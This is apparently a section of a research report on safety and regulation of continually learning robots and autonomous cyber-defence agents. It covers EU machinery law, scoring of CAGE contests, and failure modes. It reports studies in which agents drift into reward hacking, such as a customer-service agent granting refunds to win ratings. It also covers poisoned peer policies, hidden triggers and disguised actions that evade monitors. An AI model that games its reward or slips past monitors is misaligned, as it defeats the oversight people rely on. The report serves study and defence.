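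Broadly, an AI system in a machine is high-risk if it is either a safety component or the machine itself, and if the law also requires an outside body to assess the product. The meaning of "self-evolving" therefore affects whether a robot's AI counts as high-risk.

In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* changed how the AI Act applies to machinery. The Act's Articles 14, 15 and 43 no longer apply directly to high-risk AI in machines. Instead, the European Commission must add requirements to the Machinery Regulation that reflect the AI Act's rules, including Articles 14 and 15. These requirements must apply by August 2, 2028. The same date applies to high-risk AI in other products covered by EU safety law, while high-risk uses such as recruitment come under the AI Act's rules from December 2, 2027.

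The list of provisions that the Commission must carry over does not include Article 43, so robot makers lack the AI Act's explicit exemption for changes fixed in advance. That exemption requires the provider to have determined the change before the first assessment and written it into the technical documentation. The words "foreseen or planned" in the Machinery Regulation may have much the same effect, but they are vaguer. The law does not specify how detailed the plan must be, so a robot maker might argue that it "foresaw" learning from peers because its manual mentions the possibility. That argument would be weak if the maker had never assessed the hazards.

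From January 2027 until the new requirements apply, possibly as late as August 2028, learning robots will come under the Machinery Regulation without the additional AI requirements. It will still have to be possible to stop and correct the robot, but no rule will specifically cover feedback loops. *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*, an analysis by the French occupational risk organisation EUROGIP, says that the aim is to reorganise manufacturers' obligations rather than remove them, but that the effect will depend on what the Commission writes.

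### Robot standards and American practice

Laws set goals, and technical standards explain how to meet them. A manufacturer that follows a standard the EU has officially listed for a law can presume that it meets the legal requirements the standard covers. In April 2026, the EU had not yet issued its first decision listing standards under the new Regulation, according to draft minutes of the Machinery Expert Group (2026), which advises the Commission.

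The main standard for industrial robots is ISO 10218, whose 2025 edition was the first major revision since 2011. According to the trade publication OEM Magazine, the new edition spells out requirements for safety-related controls, adds rules on cybersecurity and new classes of robot, and includes a previously separate document on robots that work alongside people. None of these changes is specifically about learning.

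Part 1 of the standard covers the robot's design but, according to ANSI's *ISO 10218-1:2025*, does not treat the robot as a complete machine. Part 2 covers the robot together with its tools and surroundings, because the risks vary with the application (ISO, 2025). This is a problem for robots that copy skills from one another, since a speed that is safe for an arm holding a sponge may be dangerous for an identical arm holding a knife.

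The United States uses much the same standard under the name ANSI R15.06. According to *A3 Announces Revises Standard for Industrial Robot Safety*, work on adopting the new edition was under way in 2025. But American law generally does not require a company to obtain a certificate before selling an industrial robot. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration instead holds employers responsible for protecting their workers from serious recognised hazards. It has no regulation specifically for robots and relies on general rules, such as those on machine guarding.

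An American factory therefore has to ask whether a robot is safe today, and has less reason to ask whether it is still the machine that someone certified. This is arguably a better test for a machine that keeps changing. But no outside body has to check the robot first, so an inspector may not assess its safety until after an accident. The US does have a similar rule to Article 43 for medical devices, whose makers can get planned changes approved in advance.

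### A worked case: an arm that learns to move faster

Suppose arm A packs boxes beside people at up to 0.5 metres per second. A scanner stops it when anyone comes within 0.9 metres. Arm B does the same job behind a fence, where it has learned to pack more boxes by moving at 1 metre per second. Arm B sends this skill to arm A.

Arm A must be able to stop before a person can reach it. A simplified formula for the distance it needs is

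distance = person's speed × (reaction time + braking time) + arm's speed × reaction time + arm's braking distance + safety margin

Suppose people walk at 1.6 metres per second, the system takes 0.1 seconds to react, and the margin is 0.1 metres. At its old speed, arm A takes 0.3 seconds and 0.075 metres to brake, so it needs

1.6 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.075 + 0.1 ≈ 0.87 metres

The scanner's 0.9 metres is just enough. At the new speed, with equally strong brakes, the arm takes 0.6 seconds and 0.3 metres to stop, so it needs

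1.6 × 0.7 + 1 × 0.1 + 0.3 + 0.1 = 1.62 metres

The scanner still works as it did at the assessment, but it no longer protects people. Whether arm A needs a new assessment under the Machinery Regulation depends on how its makers built it and what its owner does.

| What happens to arm A | New assessment? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| It learns a better packing order, within its assessed speeds and movement space | No | Its risks stay the same |
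| It tries to move at 1 metre per second, but a separate controller that doesn't learn holds it to 0.5 | Probably not | The safety limit still works |
| It varies its speed between 0.3 and 0.5, as the manufacturer planned and assessed | Probably not | The manufacturer foresaw the change, and the scanner's range is still sufficient |
| The owner turns on sharing that the manufacturer never planned, then has to add a second scanner and modify the safety controls | Yes | This meets all three conditions for a substantial modification |
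| The owner does the same but only has to widen the existing scanner's zone | Unclear | The risk has increased, but the owner may not have added a protective device |
| A learned model sets the speed limit and raises it to 1 without a wider zone | The change itself is unlawful | The manufacturer had to prevent changes that could be hazardous |

In the last case, the manufacturer would also have needed a notified body to assess the arm before selling it, because the learned model performs a safety function. The notified body could test the model the arm had at the time, but not every model it might later receive from its peers. It would have to rely on limits that hold whatever the arm learns, and those are easiest to check if they are outside the learned model.

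The two cases marked "probably not" depend on how thorough the original risk assessment was. The Regulation also requires manufacturers to consider the psychological stress of working with a machine. An arm that stays under its speed limit but moves differently every morning could still make people nervous, and a manufacturer that considered only collisions would have missed this.

It is also unclear who modified arm A. The Regulation places the duties on the "natural or legal person" who carries out a substantial modification, which excludes arm B. That person is most likely the owner who turned on sharing. But if arm B belongs to another company, or the manufacturer turned on sharing through a software update, each business could argue that another made the change.

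## Can learning agents defend computer networks with little supervision?

In cyber-security, the learning agents are programs rather than robots. Researchers propose running one on each device, so that when one agent finds a defence against a new attack, the whole network can use it. Parts of this approach work in simulation, but on live networks automatic responses mostly follow fixed, human-written rules. A wrong response can do as much harm as an attack.

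### The NATO blueprint

In 2016, NATO set up a research group to design autonomous defenders for military computers. The group released a reference architecture, a blueprint for others to build from, in 2018 and revised it a year later. The revision, *Autonomous Intelligent Cyber-defense Agent (AICA) Reference Architecture Release 2.0* (Kott, Théron and colleagues, 2019), describes an agent that protects the computers on a single vehicle, ship or drone. Experts at headquarters often can't help, because the enemy may be jamming the radio or the crew may be keeping radio silence. The crew probably has neither the skills nor the time to defend the computers itself.

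If hostile software gets into a supply truck's navigation computer, the agent's sensing part collects data from the truck's computers and detects that something is wrong. The planning part lists possible responses, predicts their side effects and picks one, such as quarantining a program. The action part carries out the response, checks whether it had the intended effect and adjusts it if not. The collaboration and negotiation part finds other agents, confirms their identities and makes joint plans with them. The learning part uses the agent's record of its actions and their results to improve its later choices. It might look up similar past cases, or train a neural network to predict the reward for the next action.

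Kott and colleagues let the agent delete or quarantine software only on its own computer and under rules of engagement. When there is a connection, a remote controller can watch the agent, redirect it and update its software. Kott and colleagues admit that the agent could still "break" a friendly computer or destroy important data, but they weigh this risk against the deaths an enemy could cause if the agent did nothing. This argument is persuasive for a truck under fire but much weaker for an office, where there is usually time to phone somebody first.

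The agents can collaborate, but on a battlefield they will often have to work alone because the enemy is blocking or intercepting their messages. An agent that finds a good defence may therefore be unable to share it with the other vehicles when they need it most.

### The CAGE contests

The best-known tests of autonomous defenders are the CAGE challenges, public contests that began in 2021. Their organiser is TTCP, a defence research partnership between Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States. Entrants submit a defender that must protect a simulated network from scripted attackers. *On Autonomous Agents in a Cyber Defence Environment* (2023) describes how the task grew from one defender on a small office network to several defenders on a network of drones.

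According to TTCP's *CAGE Challenge*, the team Mindrake won the first contest. The team trained its defender by reinforcement learning. In 100-step runs against the tougher attacker, the defender lost an average of 8.09 points per run. It would have lost 10 points for every step in which the attacker controlled the most important server. *Autonomous Network Defence using Reinforcement Learning* (2024) concludes that, on average, the attacker never took that server. The average is impressive, but the defender could still have done badly in a few runs.

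Cardiff University's team won the second contest with a defender that had one expert policy for each of two attackers and a rule for choosing between them. In *Automated Cyber Defense with Generalizable Graph-based Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025), researchers slowed the attackers down by giving them a 50% chance of doing nothing on each turn. The Cardiff defender's losses rose by as much as 1,982% because its rule chose the wrong expert, even though a slower attacker should be easier to stop. The researchers' own defender, which treats the network as a graph of machines and connections, did about as well as before or better. This kind of failure is therefore avoidable, but the Cardiff defender's winning score did not indicate it.

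In the third contest, with the drones, the best entries were hand-written rules, according to *Reward Shaping for Happier Autonomous Cyber Security Agents* (2023).

The fourth contest, in 2024, was the first to combine several defenders with a large office-style network. Kiely, Ahiskali and colleagues, in *Exploring the Efficacy of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Cyber Defence*, explain that a single defender scales poorly to large networks. Their contest therefore has five defenders, each responsible for its own part of a simulated military base. Some can exchange messages of only 8 bits, enough for 256 different signals. The number of machines changes with every run, so a defender can't memorise the layout.

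In TTCP's *CAGE Challenge 4*, a team starts each run with zero points and can only lose them. It loses points when the attacker succeeds and when the base's simulated users can't work, for instance because a defender is rebuilding their computer. In the most critical zone during a mission, the team loses 10 points for one user's failed work, the same as for a successful disruption by the attacker. This is a sensible way to score a defender, since an outage harms the base whether the attacker or the defender causes it.

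The users also cause false alerts. Each of their actions has a 1% chance of looking malicious, so 80 users acting at every step would set off about 400 false alerts in a 500-step run.

The best learned defender came fifth overall, behind four sets of hand-written rules. Its designers had trained five policies separately, one for each part of the base, so it acted in a decentralised way. But the contest does not require defenders to learn during a run or to teach each other what they learn, so even the winning score would be little evidence of whether a defence can spread from one device to the rest.

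### How much the scores mean

Rice, Park and Kwasinski (2026), in *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures*, reran two learned defenders from the fourth contest's simulator. KEEP was the entry that came fifth, and H-MARL Expert uses a higher-level policy to direct more specialised ones. The researchers also wrote a harsher attacker that had the same actions available but concentrated on causing disruption.

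| Defender | Published score | Score when rerun | Score against the harsher attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| KEEP | −193.68 | −191.34 | −1,115.65 |
| H-MARL Expert | −129.53 | −131.34 | −842.76 |

The published scores held up well, but losses grew about sixfold when the attacker's priorities changed. A real attacker's priorities may differ from those the defender trained against.

Some of the score also has little to do with stopping attacks. The simulator deducts one point each time a defender orders a machine restored (rebuilt from a clean copy), a penalty missing from the contest's published reward tables. This penalty made up 41.4% of KEEP's losses and about four fifths of the gap between the two defenders, so H-MARL Expert led mostly because it ordered fewer restores. Fewer restores would still matter in a hospital, where every rebuild interrupts somebody's work. By its designers' own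 criterion, only 45.6% of KEEP's recoveries were correct.

Luck also affects scores. Two identical copies of KEEP could score up to 14.9 points apart on the same 100 test runs, because the policy chooses its actions partly at random. The top two entries on the contest's leaderboard were only 4.65 points apart.

The most worrying result for human oversight is that the simulator discards, without an error message, any order a supervisor sends while a defender is still busy with its previous action. Rice and colleagues tested this with a scripted supervisor rather than a person. Holding each order until the defender was free improved the scores by 25 to 28 points against the standard attacker, and by 173 and 316 points against the harsher one. A live system could have the same fault, leaving a person wrongly believing they had cancelled a shutdown. It should at least confirm each override it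 carries out.

### From simulators to live networks

Rice and colleagues know of no live network defended by an agent that learned its responses through reinforcement learning. Many organisations do automate some responses with playbooks, which are fixed rules that disconnect or rebuild a machine without human approval when a known warning sign appears.

Nobody can let an untrained agent practise on a network that people are using, so agents learn in simulators, which are much simpler than real networks. In the fourth CAGE contest, restoring a machine takes five steps and has no built-in chance of failure. An actual rebuild might take hours, and the backup might be out of date. The designers of KEEP add that somebody would still have to translate its simple actions into real security rules and study how they affect the people using the network.

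It is also hard to tell on a live network whether a defence has worked. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports the view of Dave Chismon, a senior official at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), that an attacker's program gets a clear signal when it succeeds, but defence "doesn't always have a clear success state". This is a serious obstacle to reinforcement learning, because engineers have no clear basis for the reward. A quiet network could mean that the defence worked, that nobody attacked, or that nobody noticed the attack. A simulator can calculate the reward because it tracks which machines the attacker controls.

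### Sharing beliefs between neighbours

A British project comes closer to a network that protects itself. Smith Institute's *Building decentralised network resilience through adaptive social learning* describes defensive agents that the company developed for the UK Ministry of Defence's research laboratory. Each agent monitors its own device, estimates whether something is wrong and sends that estimate to its neighbours. The agent compares any warning from a neighbour with its own observations and may discount it, so one compromised device cannot easily mislead the rest.

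A typical message is about 256 bytes, far smaller than the masks that MOSAIC's agents exchange, so even a very poor connection could carry it. The software needed only about 3.9 megabytes of memory per device.

The researchers trained the agents on small simulated networks and then ran them on networks of up to 121 devices without retraining. According to Smith Institute, the agents also kept working when the researchers removed up to 62% of the connections. Both results are encouraging, because retraining for every new network would be expensive and real networks lose connections during an attack. But the company does not say what share of attacks the agents stopped or how often they responded to false alarms.

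The messages also contain beliefs rather than skills. An agent can warn its neighbours that an attack is probably under way, and they can respond with policies they already have. If none of those policies works, the warning alone won't give them a better one.

### Language-model agents

Since 2025, researchers have also been testing large language models as defenders. *Large Language Models are Autonomous Cyber Defenders* (2025) tested them in the fourth CAGE contest's simulator, both on their own and in teams with agents trained by reinforcement learning. A language model doesn't need separate training for each network, and it can explain in words its reasons for disconnecting a machine. The explanation would be useful to a supervisor, although it may not match what led the model to its choice.

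The strongest results are in repairing software before anyone attacks it. In August 2025, a system from Team Atlanta won a two-year DARPA contest in which autonomous programs found and patched flaws in open-source software. DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that anyone can use the systems. Repairing software this way is easier to supervise than responding to a live attack, because developers can test a patch before they release it.

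But a patch only helps once somebody installs it, and faster AI alone won't remove that delay. Jim O'Neill, then the US deputy health secretary, said that patching a flaw takes an average of 491 days in health care, compared with 60 to 90 days in most other industries. Hospitals run around the clock, often on old and specialised equipment, and "they don't get to reboot", as CyberScoop quoted O'Neill.

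The UK government is now trying advanced models in its own cyber-defence work, according to *When AI Leaves the Lab*. In July 2026, the NCSC announced a national system, Cyber Shield, in which agents would find weaknesses and defend against threats in real time. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Touts National Scale, AI-Powered “Cyber Shield” for Defense* reports that each organisation would control its own agents, which would communicate securely with agents elsewhere. The NCSC imagines the agents working "without necessarily needing human intervention", according to Computer Weekly. Cyber Shield is still only a plan, but it is perhaps the closest of the current official plans to the original proposal.

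### The pressure to respond faster

On November 24, 2026, the NCSC published *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, a report on attacks in which AI agents do much of the work. The agency had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* that the agents worked faster than human attackers, cost little to run and did not get tired.

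This is a good reason to speed up defence, but not necessarily to hand it to learning agents. The NCSC found that the attacks used no new weaknesses and were easy to detect, and that ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly all of them. An organisation that hasn't installed last year's updates would gain more from installing them than from buying an autonomous defender. The NCSC also warned that future attacks may be harder to detect.

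In September, Chismon had already said that autonomous defence was not ready to be relied on. He advised organisations to start with low-risk uses, such as having AI summarise reports for human analysts.

### Waiting twenty minutes for approval

Suppose an attack on a hospital starts on one computer and the number of affected computers doubles every four minutes. After four minutes, the hospital's defence agent raises the alarm. It can stop the attack by disconnecting a server, but the person on duty takes 20 minutes to answer.

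| Minute | If the agent waits for approval | If the agent acts at once |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 computer affected | 1 computer affected |
| 4 | 2 affected, and the agent asks for approval | 2 affected, and the agent disconnects the server |
| 12 | 8 affected | 2 affected |
| 24 | 64 affected, and the person approves | 2 affected, and the person reviews the decision |

Waiting costs the hospital 62 more computers. If each takes five hours of somebody's time to repair, that is 310 hours.

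But suppose the alarm is false, and the server holds the medication records that 300 staff are using. If the agent disconnects it and the person reconnects it 20 minutes later, the staff lose 100 hours between them. If the alarm is real, the person would have disconnected the server anyway, so this cost matters only when the alarm is false. Let p be the probability that the alarm is real. The agent should act at once if

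p × 310 > (1 − p) × 100

which is true when p is above about 24%.

The answer depends heavily on what the agent does. If it could stop the attack by disconnecting one person's laptop, a mistake would waste 20 minutes of that person's time, and it would be worth acting at once if the agent were more than about 0.1% sure. If it instead spent six hours rebuilding the medication server, a mistake would waste 1,800 hours of people's time, and the agent would need to be at least 85% sure. An agent that was right only 45.6% of the time, as KEEP was, should disconnect the server but not rebuild it.

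It also depends on how quickly the person answers. If somebody always answered within four minutes, the attack would reach only four computers before approval, and a false alarm would last only four minutes. The agent would then need to estimate about a 67% chance of a real attack before disconnecting the server without asking. A hospital can therefore make approval much more practical by paying for enough night staff.

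Counting hours leaves out harm to patients, which matters most. A doctor who can't check a patient's allergies for 20 minutes could make a fatal mistake, and a few such mistakes would outweigh the hours lost on any number of laptops. But an attack that spread for 20 minutes could also take down the medication server. The calculation also assumes that the agent's estimate of p is accurate, and an overconfident agent would act too often.

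### What the agent can undo

The NCSC suggests that organisations judge an automatic action by its reach, impact, criticality, predictability and reversibility. Reversibility is especially useful in the hospital because a person can correct the agent afterwards instead of approving every action beforehand. The table applies these criteria to some common actions.

| Action | How a person can undo it | Should the agent act before asking? |
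|---|---|---|
| Collect more data from a computer | There is nothing to undo | Yes |
| Set up a decoy to reveal an intruder | Switch it off | Yes |
| Disconnect an office laptop | Reconnect it | Yes, with a limit on how many at once |
| Block traffic between two parts of the network | Allow it again | Usually, if no vital service needs it |
| Quarantine a file | Put it back | Usually, but not on vital equipment |
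| Disconnect the medication server | Reconnect it, although the interruption may already have harmed a patient | Only if the hospital has agreed to this in advance and has a working fallback |
| Rebuild a computer from a backup | Recover newer files, if somebody copied them first | No |
| Delete data permanently | Impossible without another copy | No |

Reversibility is not enough, because reconnecting the medication server takes seconds but cannot undo any harm patients suffered while it was disconnected. Predictability matters too, since an action that is harmless on one laptop could stop a scanner that depends on an old program.

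Many small actions can also add up to a large one. An agent that is allowed to disconnect any laptop without asking could respond to a false alarm by disconnecting all 2,000. Engineers can prevent this by requiring a person's approval after, say, ten disconnections. They can also make a block expire after 20 minutes unless somebody renews it, but if nobody responds overnight, a real attack could then resume.

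The person also needs a way to reach the machine to undo the action. In July 2024, a faulty update to CrowdStrike's security software crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, disrupting hospitals and airlines. CrowdStrike withdrew the update in little more than an hour, but many of the computers could no longer start normally, and staff had to repair them by hand. No learning agent was involved, but the update spread to millions of devices faster than anyone could check it, and defences would spread in much the same way by design under the proposal for shared learning.

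A safer version would separate receiving a defence from using it. If one hospital's agent learned to block a new attack, agents at other hospitals could receive the defence at once, test it on a few laptops and wait for a person to approve it before applying it to any system that patients depend on.

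## What can go wrong when agents keep changing after they were tested?

A test covers an agent only as it was on the day of the test. An agent that keeps learning can later lose a safety rule, find an unwanted way to earn its reward, or copy a bad skill from another agent. Researchers have produced such failures in experiments, mostly with simulated robots and language-model agents. They have also built safeguards, but these tend to slow learning, and all of them miss some failures.

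### Forgetting a safe behaviour

Catastrophic forgetting can erase a safety rule as well as a skill, even if the rule also applies to the new task. A drone that learned to stay ten metres away from people while searching forest could start flying too close to them as it learns to search snow.

In *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments*, Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot arm to close a tap, push a button and close a drawer, then repeat all three, without tipping over a coffee mug in the way. A learning method with a built-in safety constraint succeeded at 85% of the tasks. But its safety violations rose sharply when the task changed from the tap to the button, even though the rule about the mug stayed the same, and again when the button task returned.

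Another method protected old knowledge by adding a penalty during training:

penalty = Σᵢ (λ/2) × Fᵢ × (θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

Here θᵢ* is the value of parameter i after an earlier task, θᵢ is its value now, Fᵢ measures how much the earlier task depended on it, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Training therefore mostly changes parameters that mattered little to the earlier task. The method also deducted points for tipping the mug. It avoided the jump in violations but succeeded at only 14% of the tasks. An arm that rarely finishes a task may have fewer chances to knock something over, so avoiding the jump is weaker evidence of safety than it seems.

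The trade-off was milder for a simulated running robot that had to obey a speed limit as it lost and regained its legs. The protective method cut speeding penalties by about 95% and earned about a fifth less reward than an ordinary learner. However, Coursey and colleagues told their agents when the task had changed, and no one would tell a drone that it had crossed the snowline.

MOSAIC, the sharing algorithm described earlier, avoids overwriting by using separate masks. But a safety rule that a drone has learned only in its forest mask won't automatically carry over to its snow mask.

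### Rewards that measure the wrong thing

A simulator has the hikers' locations, so it can correctly award the 100 points for finding one. In the real valley, a drone that keeps learning needs a reward it can measure itself, perhaps from its own detector. If the detector mistakes sun-warmed rocks for people, the drone can learn to collect points by flying from rock to rock, which researchers call reward hacking.

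Language-model agents that learn from memory can also change after testing. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) describes an agent that saves episodes that earned good feedback and looks up similar ones when making a new decision. These saved episodes can cause the agent's behaviour to drift even though the model's parameters stay the same.

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, simulated 100 rounds of customer service and tested the agent every ten rounds. Its safety record was stable until, between rounds 50 and 60, it granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. The agent then began to treat refunds as a way to get good ratings, and its safety record collapsed, which a test at round 50 would not have predicted.

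The researchers also gave seven leading models of the time memories of past work in sales, service, medicine and finance. In one medical case, an agent told a user with a gunshot wound to take deep breaths, because reassuring people had worked before. The models never made an unsafe choice without the memories, but with them, models including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did so in more than 60% of cases. The researchers wrote these cases to expose the weakness, so the figure does not estimate how often it would occur in ordinary use.

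Reward hacking can occur in a drone's small policy, even though it works differently from a language model, because reward hacking only requires a reward that can be wrong. The survey *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026) extends the warning about self-modifying agents to robots and adds that such robots may gain abilities beyond their original design.

### A bad policy from a peer

Soltoggio and colleagues list malicious attacks and errors as one of the two main risks of a learning collective, because knowledge from another agent may be wrong or meant to deceive. Nath and colleagues, who developed MOSAIC, warn that flawed policies "may spread rapidly".

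A bad policy could get past MOSAIC's filters because they rely on the fingerprint and score that each peer reports about itself. If a compromised drone reports a score of 0.95 for a policy that should score 0.1, the filters offer no protection. Even an accurate score can mislead, since a drone that finds hikers quickly by flying dangerously low may have the highest score in the team.

The borrowing agent has some protection because it keeps adjusting the weight it gives each mask. Training can reduce the influence of a borrowed mask that lowers the agent's reward, but it won't do so for one that raises both the reward and the danger.

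Agents can also be very bad at noticing malicious code in software they reuse. Shao and colleagues hid such code in copies of eight popular software projects and asked six language models to turn the projects into tools. The model that refused most often still refused only 7.28% of the 371 samples.

### Agents that adapt to one another

A drone's surroundings include the other drones. When one drone changes its policy, it changes the problem the others have learned to solve, so the group can fail even if each drone behaves sensibly.

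Suppose two drones regularly meet in a narrow gorge, where each can fly high or low. Both fly high and nearly collide, so each learns to fly low next time. Then both fly low, nearly collide again and switch back. Each drone responds correctly to what the other did last time, and engineers would find nothing wrong if they tested either one against a drone whose model no longer changes. They can prevent the problem with a fixed rule, such as making northbound drones fly high.

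Automated systems have fallen into similar loops. In 2011, two booksellers on Amazon used pricing programs that reacted to each other. One set its price at about 1.27 times its rival's, and the other at about 0.998 times the first's, so the price of a biology book about flies climbed above $23 million. These programs followed fixed rules, and learning agents would be harder to predict because their rules would also change.

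There is less evidence about robots that learn. In one of the MOSAIC experiments, performance dropped suddenly at times, which shows that sharing knowledge can disrupt a working policy. But each agent had a separate task, so the experiments could not show what happens when agents get in one another's way. Nath and colleagues also warn that agents that learn when to communicate might learn to take knowledge without contributing any.

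### Spread and recall

The other main risk that Soltoggio and colleagues describe is that a harmful skill could spread "before human intervention". As an illustration, suppose one agent in a collective of 100 has a bad policy, and every agent that has it passes it to one more agent each minute. The number of holders doubles every minute:

holders after t minutes = 2ᵗ

After six minutes, 64 agents have the policy, and after seven minutes all 100 do. A person who needs half an hour to review it finishes 23 minutes after the last agent has received it. The policy would spread more slowly if links failed or if agents requested skills only when they needed them, but it would have to take more than four times as long to reach every agent for the review to finish first.

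The operator then has to remove the bad policy. Suppose a recall order reaches 90 agents but misses ten that are behind a ridge. When those ten start sharing again, all 100 can have the policy within four minutes, unless the other agents keep a list of policies to refuse. Such a list may not be enough in a system like MOSAIC, where agents merge borrowed masks into their own, because part of the bad policy could survive in a mask with a different identifier.

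Soltoggio and colleagues warn that shutting down some agents may not remove knowledge that has already spread to others, and that the remaining agents may find it hard to unlearn that knowledge. The repairs that Shao and colleagues tried support the second point. These repairs were mostly added instructions, such as telling an agent to treat its memories as references and make its own decision.

| What the agent learned from | Measure | Before learning | After learning | After repair |
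|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memories of coding tasks | Harmful requests refused | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Automatic changes to its sequence of working steps | Harmful requests refused | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |
| Memories of feedback on its work | Unsafe choices | 0% | 71.8% | 51.4% |

After learning had changed a model's parameters, extra safety training raised its share of safe answers only slightly, from 59.5% to 62.75%. The repairs tested were low-effort first attempts, and better ones may be possible. For now, an operator is safer keeping a copy of the earlier version than relying on a repair.

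### Testing a skill before accepting it

Soltoggio and colleagues recommend that agents test and validate borrowed knowledge before using it. This takes time, especially if the failure is rare. Suppose a borrowed policy crashes once in every 100 flights. Twenty simulated flights have only a

1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 18%

chance of revealing the problem. A 95% chance requires about 300 flights, or five hours if each simulation takes a minute. A large computer could do this much faster, but a drone searching for a hiker has little computing power to spare.

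Quicker checks help, but they are not enough. When Shao and colleagues explicitly told the most careful model to judge whether each software project was safe, it refused 69.0% of the malicious samples, up from 7.28%, but still let nearly a third through. Malicious code can also stay inactive during a test and run only when a particular trigger occurs.

Even a perfect test result may reveal little about the system being tested. In *Governable Individuals*, Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) gave two language models from different companies, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, a 24-question test of how they would behave under an operator's rules. The models gave identical answers, so this test could not show whether a supplier had swapped one for the other.

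Soltoggio and colleagues also suggest accepting knowledge only from a small group of trusted agents. This adds little delay and blocks knowledge from agents outside the group, but the group loses anything useful those agents have learned, and a trusted drone can still pass on an error by accident.

### Combining lessons when some agents are faulty

Agents that combine lessons from many peers can limit the influence of any one peer, for example by using the median instead of the average. If five drones propose changing a parameter by 10, 11, 12, 11 and 500, the average is 108.8, which is useless, but the median is 11.

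Attackers can get around rules designed to withstand attacks by making their updates look plausible. Fang, Wang and Gong (2025), in *Provably Robust Federated Reinforcement Learning*, simulated 30 agents learning to balance a pole on a moving cart. One such rule scored 500 when all the agents were honest and 101.4 when nine were malicious and used the researchers' new attack.

They then divided the agents into five groups. Each group trained its own policy, and the five policies voted on every action. This brought the score back to 500, but it required a central server and running five policies instead of one.

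The mathematical guarantee for this method also covers far fewer malicious agents than the nine in the reported result. With five groups, it covers at most two, because two agents can corrupt no more than two groups and the other three can outvote them. Nine malicious agents could have corrupted all five groups, so the method also relied on filtering within each group, and it remained vulnerable when the groups used plain averaging.

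Removing the server makes the problem harder. Lee and Panagou (2026), in *Fully Byzantine-Resilient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, cite earlier work showing that a single malicious agent can destabilise cooperative learning, and that agents generally can't learn the best policies when some of them are faulty. Their method solves an easier problem, in which every agent is honest but an attacker corrupts some of the messages. Agents relay the messages they receive, and each accepts a message only if enough identical copies arrive. Lee and Panagou prove that, under certain conditions, the agents then learn exactly what they would have learned without the attack.

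If eight drones can all communicate with one another, each message can reach its recipient by seven routes, one direct and six through other drones. Accepting a message only when four copies match protects against three corrupted transmissions per round, but the drones must send 392 copies per round instead of 56. This check also can't detect when a drone has learned a wrong lesson and sends it to the others, because all seven copies will match.

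Another approach is to identify the faulty agents and ignore them. *BARD-MARL* (2026) tests this in simulations where 10%, 20% or 30% of traffic signals are faulty. However, the researchers give the detector this percentage, which a real operator wouldn't know.

Methods that discount unusual lessons can also lose useful ones when a team works in varied conditions. What the first drone learns about searching snow will differ from what all the others have learned, so a filter could discard that lesson just before the other drones need it.

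### Limits outside the learned part

A separate controller that doesn't learn can enforce a drone's speed limit or minimum distance from people, whatever action the learned policy selects. Further training can't remove these limits, because it never changes the controller. The check adds almost no delay, but it also rules out some useful actions. For example, a drone that must stay 20 metres above the ground can't look under a low ledge.

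Fixed limits prevent only the harms that somebody foresaw and could express as a limit, so a search drone can obey all of them and still fly past a missing hiker.

Qin and colleagues extend the idea by separating what a robot may learn from what it may do. The robot could freely learn to grip a flexible glass shelf lower down. But if it learned to override its grip limits whenever it was uncertain, it would need a person's signed approval before acting on that rule. A monitor outside the learned model would judge each action by its effects, including what it reads, changes or spends.

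The researchers tested this in software with 32 disguised attempts to break the rules. A monitor that checked only the names of actions wrongly allowed 24 of them, while one that traced their effects allowed none. The result is strong for a small test, but it depends on the monitor being able to determine every relevant effect. This is feasible for a restricted set of software actions but impossible in general for arbitrary programs. It may be harder still for a drone, because the monitor would also have to account for physical effects, such as the drone blowing air onto a loose rock.

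This approach adds little delay while the robot stays within its permissions. To go beyond them, the robot has to wait for a person's approval, and people who receive too many requests may start approving them without reading them. The permissions may also be too loose or too strict. Qin and colleagues, who built the system they describe, know of no demonstration that follows one robot through its whole working life.

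### Slower release, rollback and logs

Staged release gives a new skill to a few agents first. Suppose that, in the illustration above, each agent that receives the policy must wait 30 minutes before passing it on. If the first holder still sends one copy a minute, 31 agents have the policy when the review ends, instead of all 100. If it is limited to two copies before then, three agents have the policy.

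But good skills also spread more slowly. If drone 3 learns to search snow at noon, most of the team won't receive the skill until after 12:30, which could be too late for a hiker. A short trial also misses failures that take time to develop, such as the customer service agent's, which appeared only after more than 50 rounds.

If a bad skill gets through anyway, rollback restores an earlier version of the agent. This can be quick if the agent has kept a copy and can receive the order. However, the agent loses everything useful it has learned since that version, and the operator needs to know when the agent acquired the bad skill to choose a version without it.

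A log can show where each of an agent's skills came from. Keeping it takes storage but little time. The log doesn't prevent failures. It is also useless if a compromised agent can rewrite it, so Qin and colleagues propose signed records. They also describe staged release and rollback, but did not measure how well these work.

After many exchanges, almost every policy in a team may derive partly from the bad one. The operator would then know exactly how far it had spread but might still have to roll back all 100 agents.

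### Are many diverse agents safer than one model?

Soltoggio and colleagues argue that failures of individual agents are less catastrophic than the failure of a single central model that controls a large system. They see a decentralised group of independent agents, possibly with different goals, as an important safety feature.

Whether this holds depends on which failures matter. Suppose one team of eight drones has separate policies, each with an independent 10% chance of failing in fog, while another team of eight shares a single policy, which has a 10% chance of failing on all of them at once.

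| | Eight independent policies | One shared policy |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of drones that fail | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Chance that all eight fail | 1 in 100 million | 10% |
| Chance that at least one fails | 57% | 10% |

Diversity among agents makes it extremely unlikely that they will all fail together, but the average number of failures stays the same. This helps greatly in a search, where one working drone may be enough to find a missing hiker. But diversity also makes at least one failure much more likely, which is a disadvantage when a single failure can kill somebody, as with armed drones over a town.

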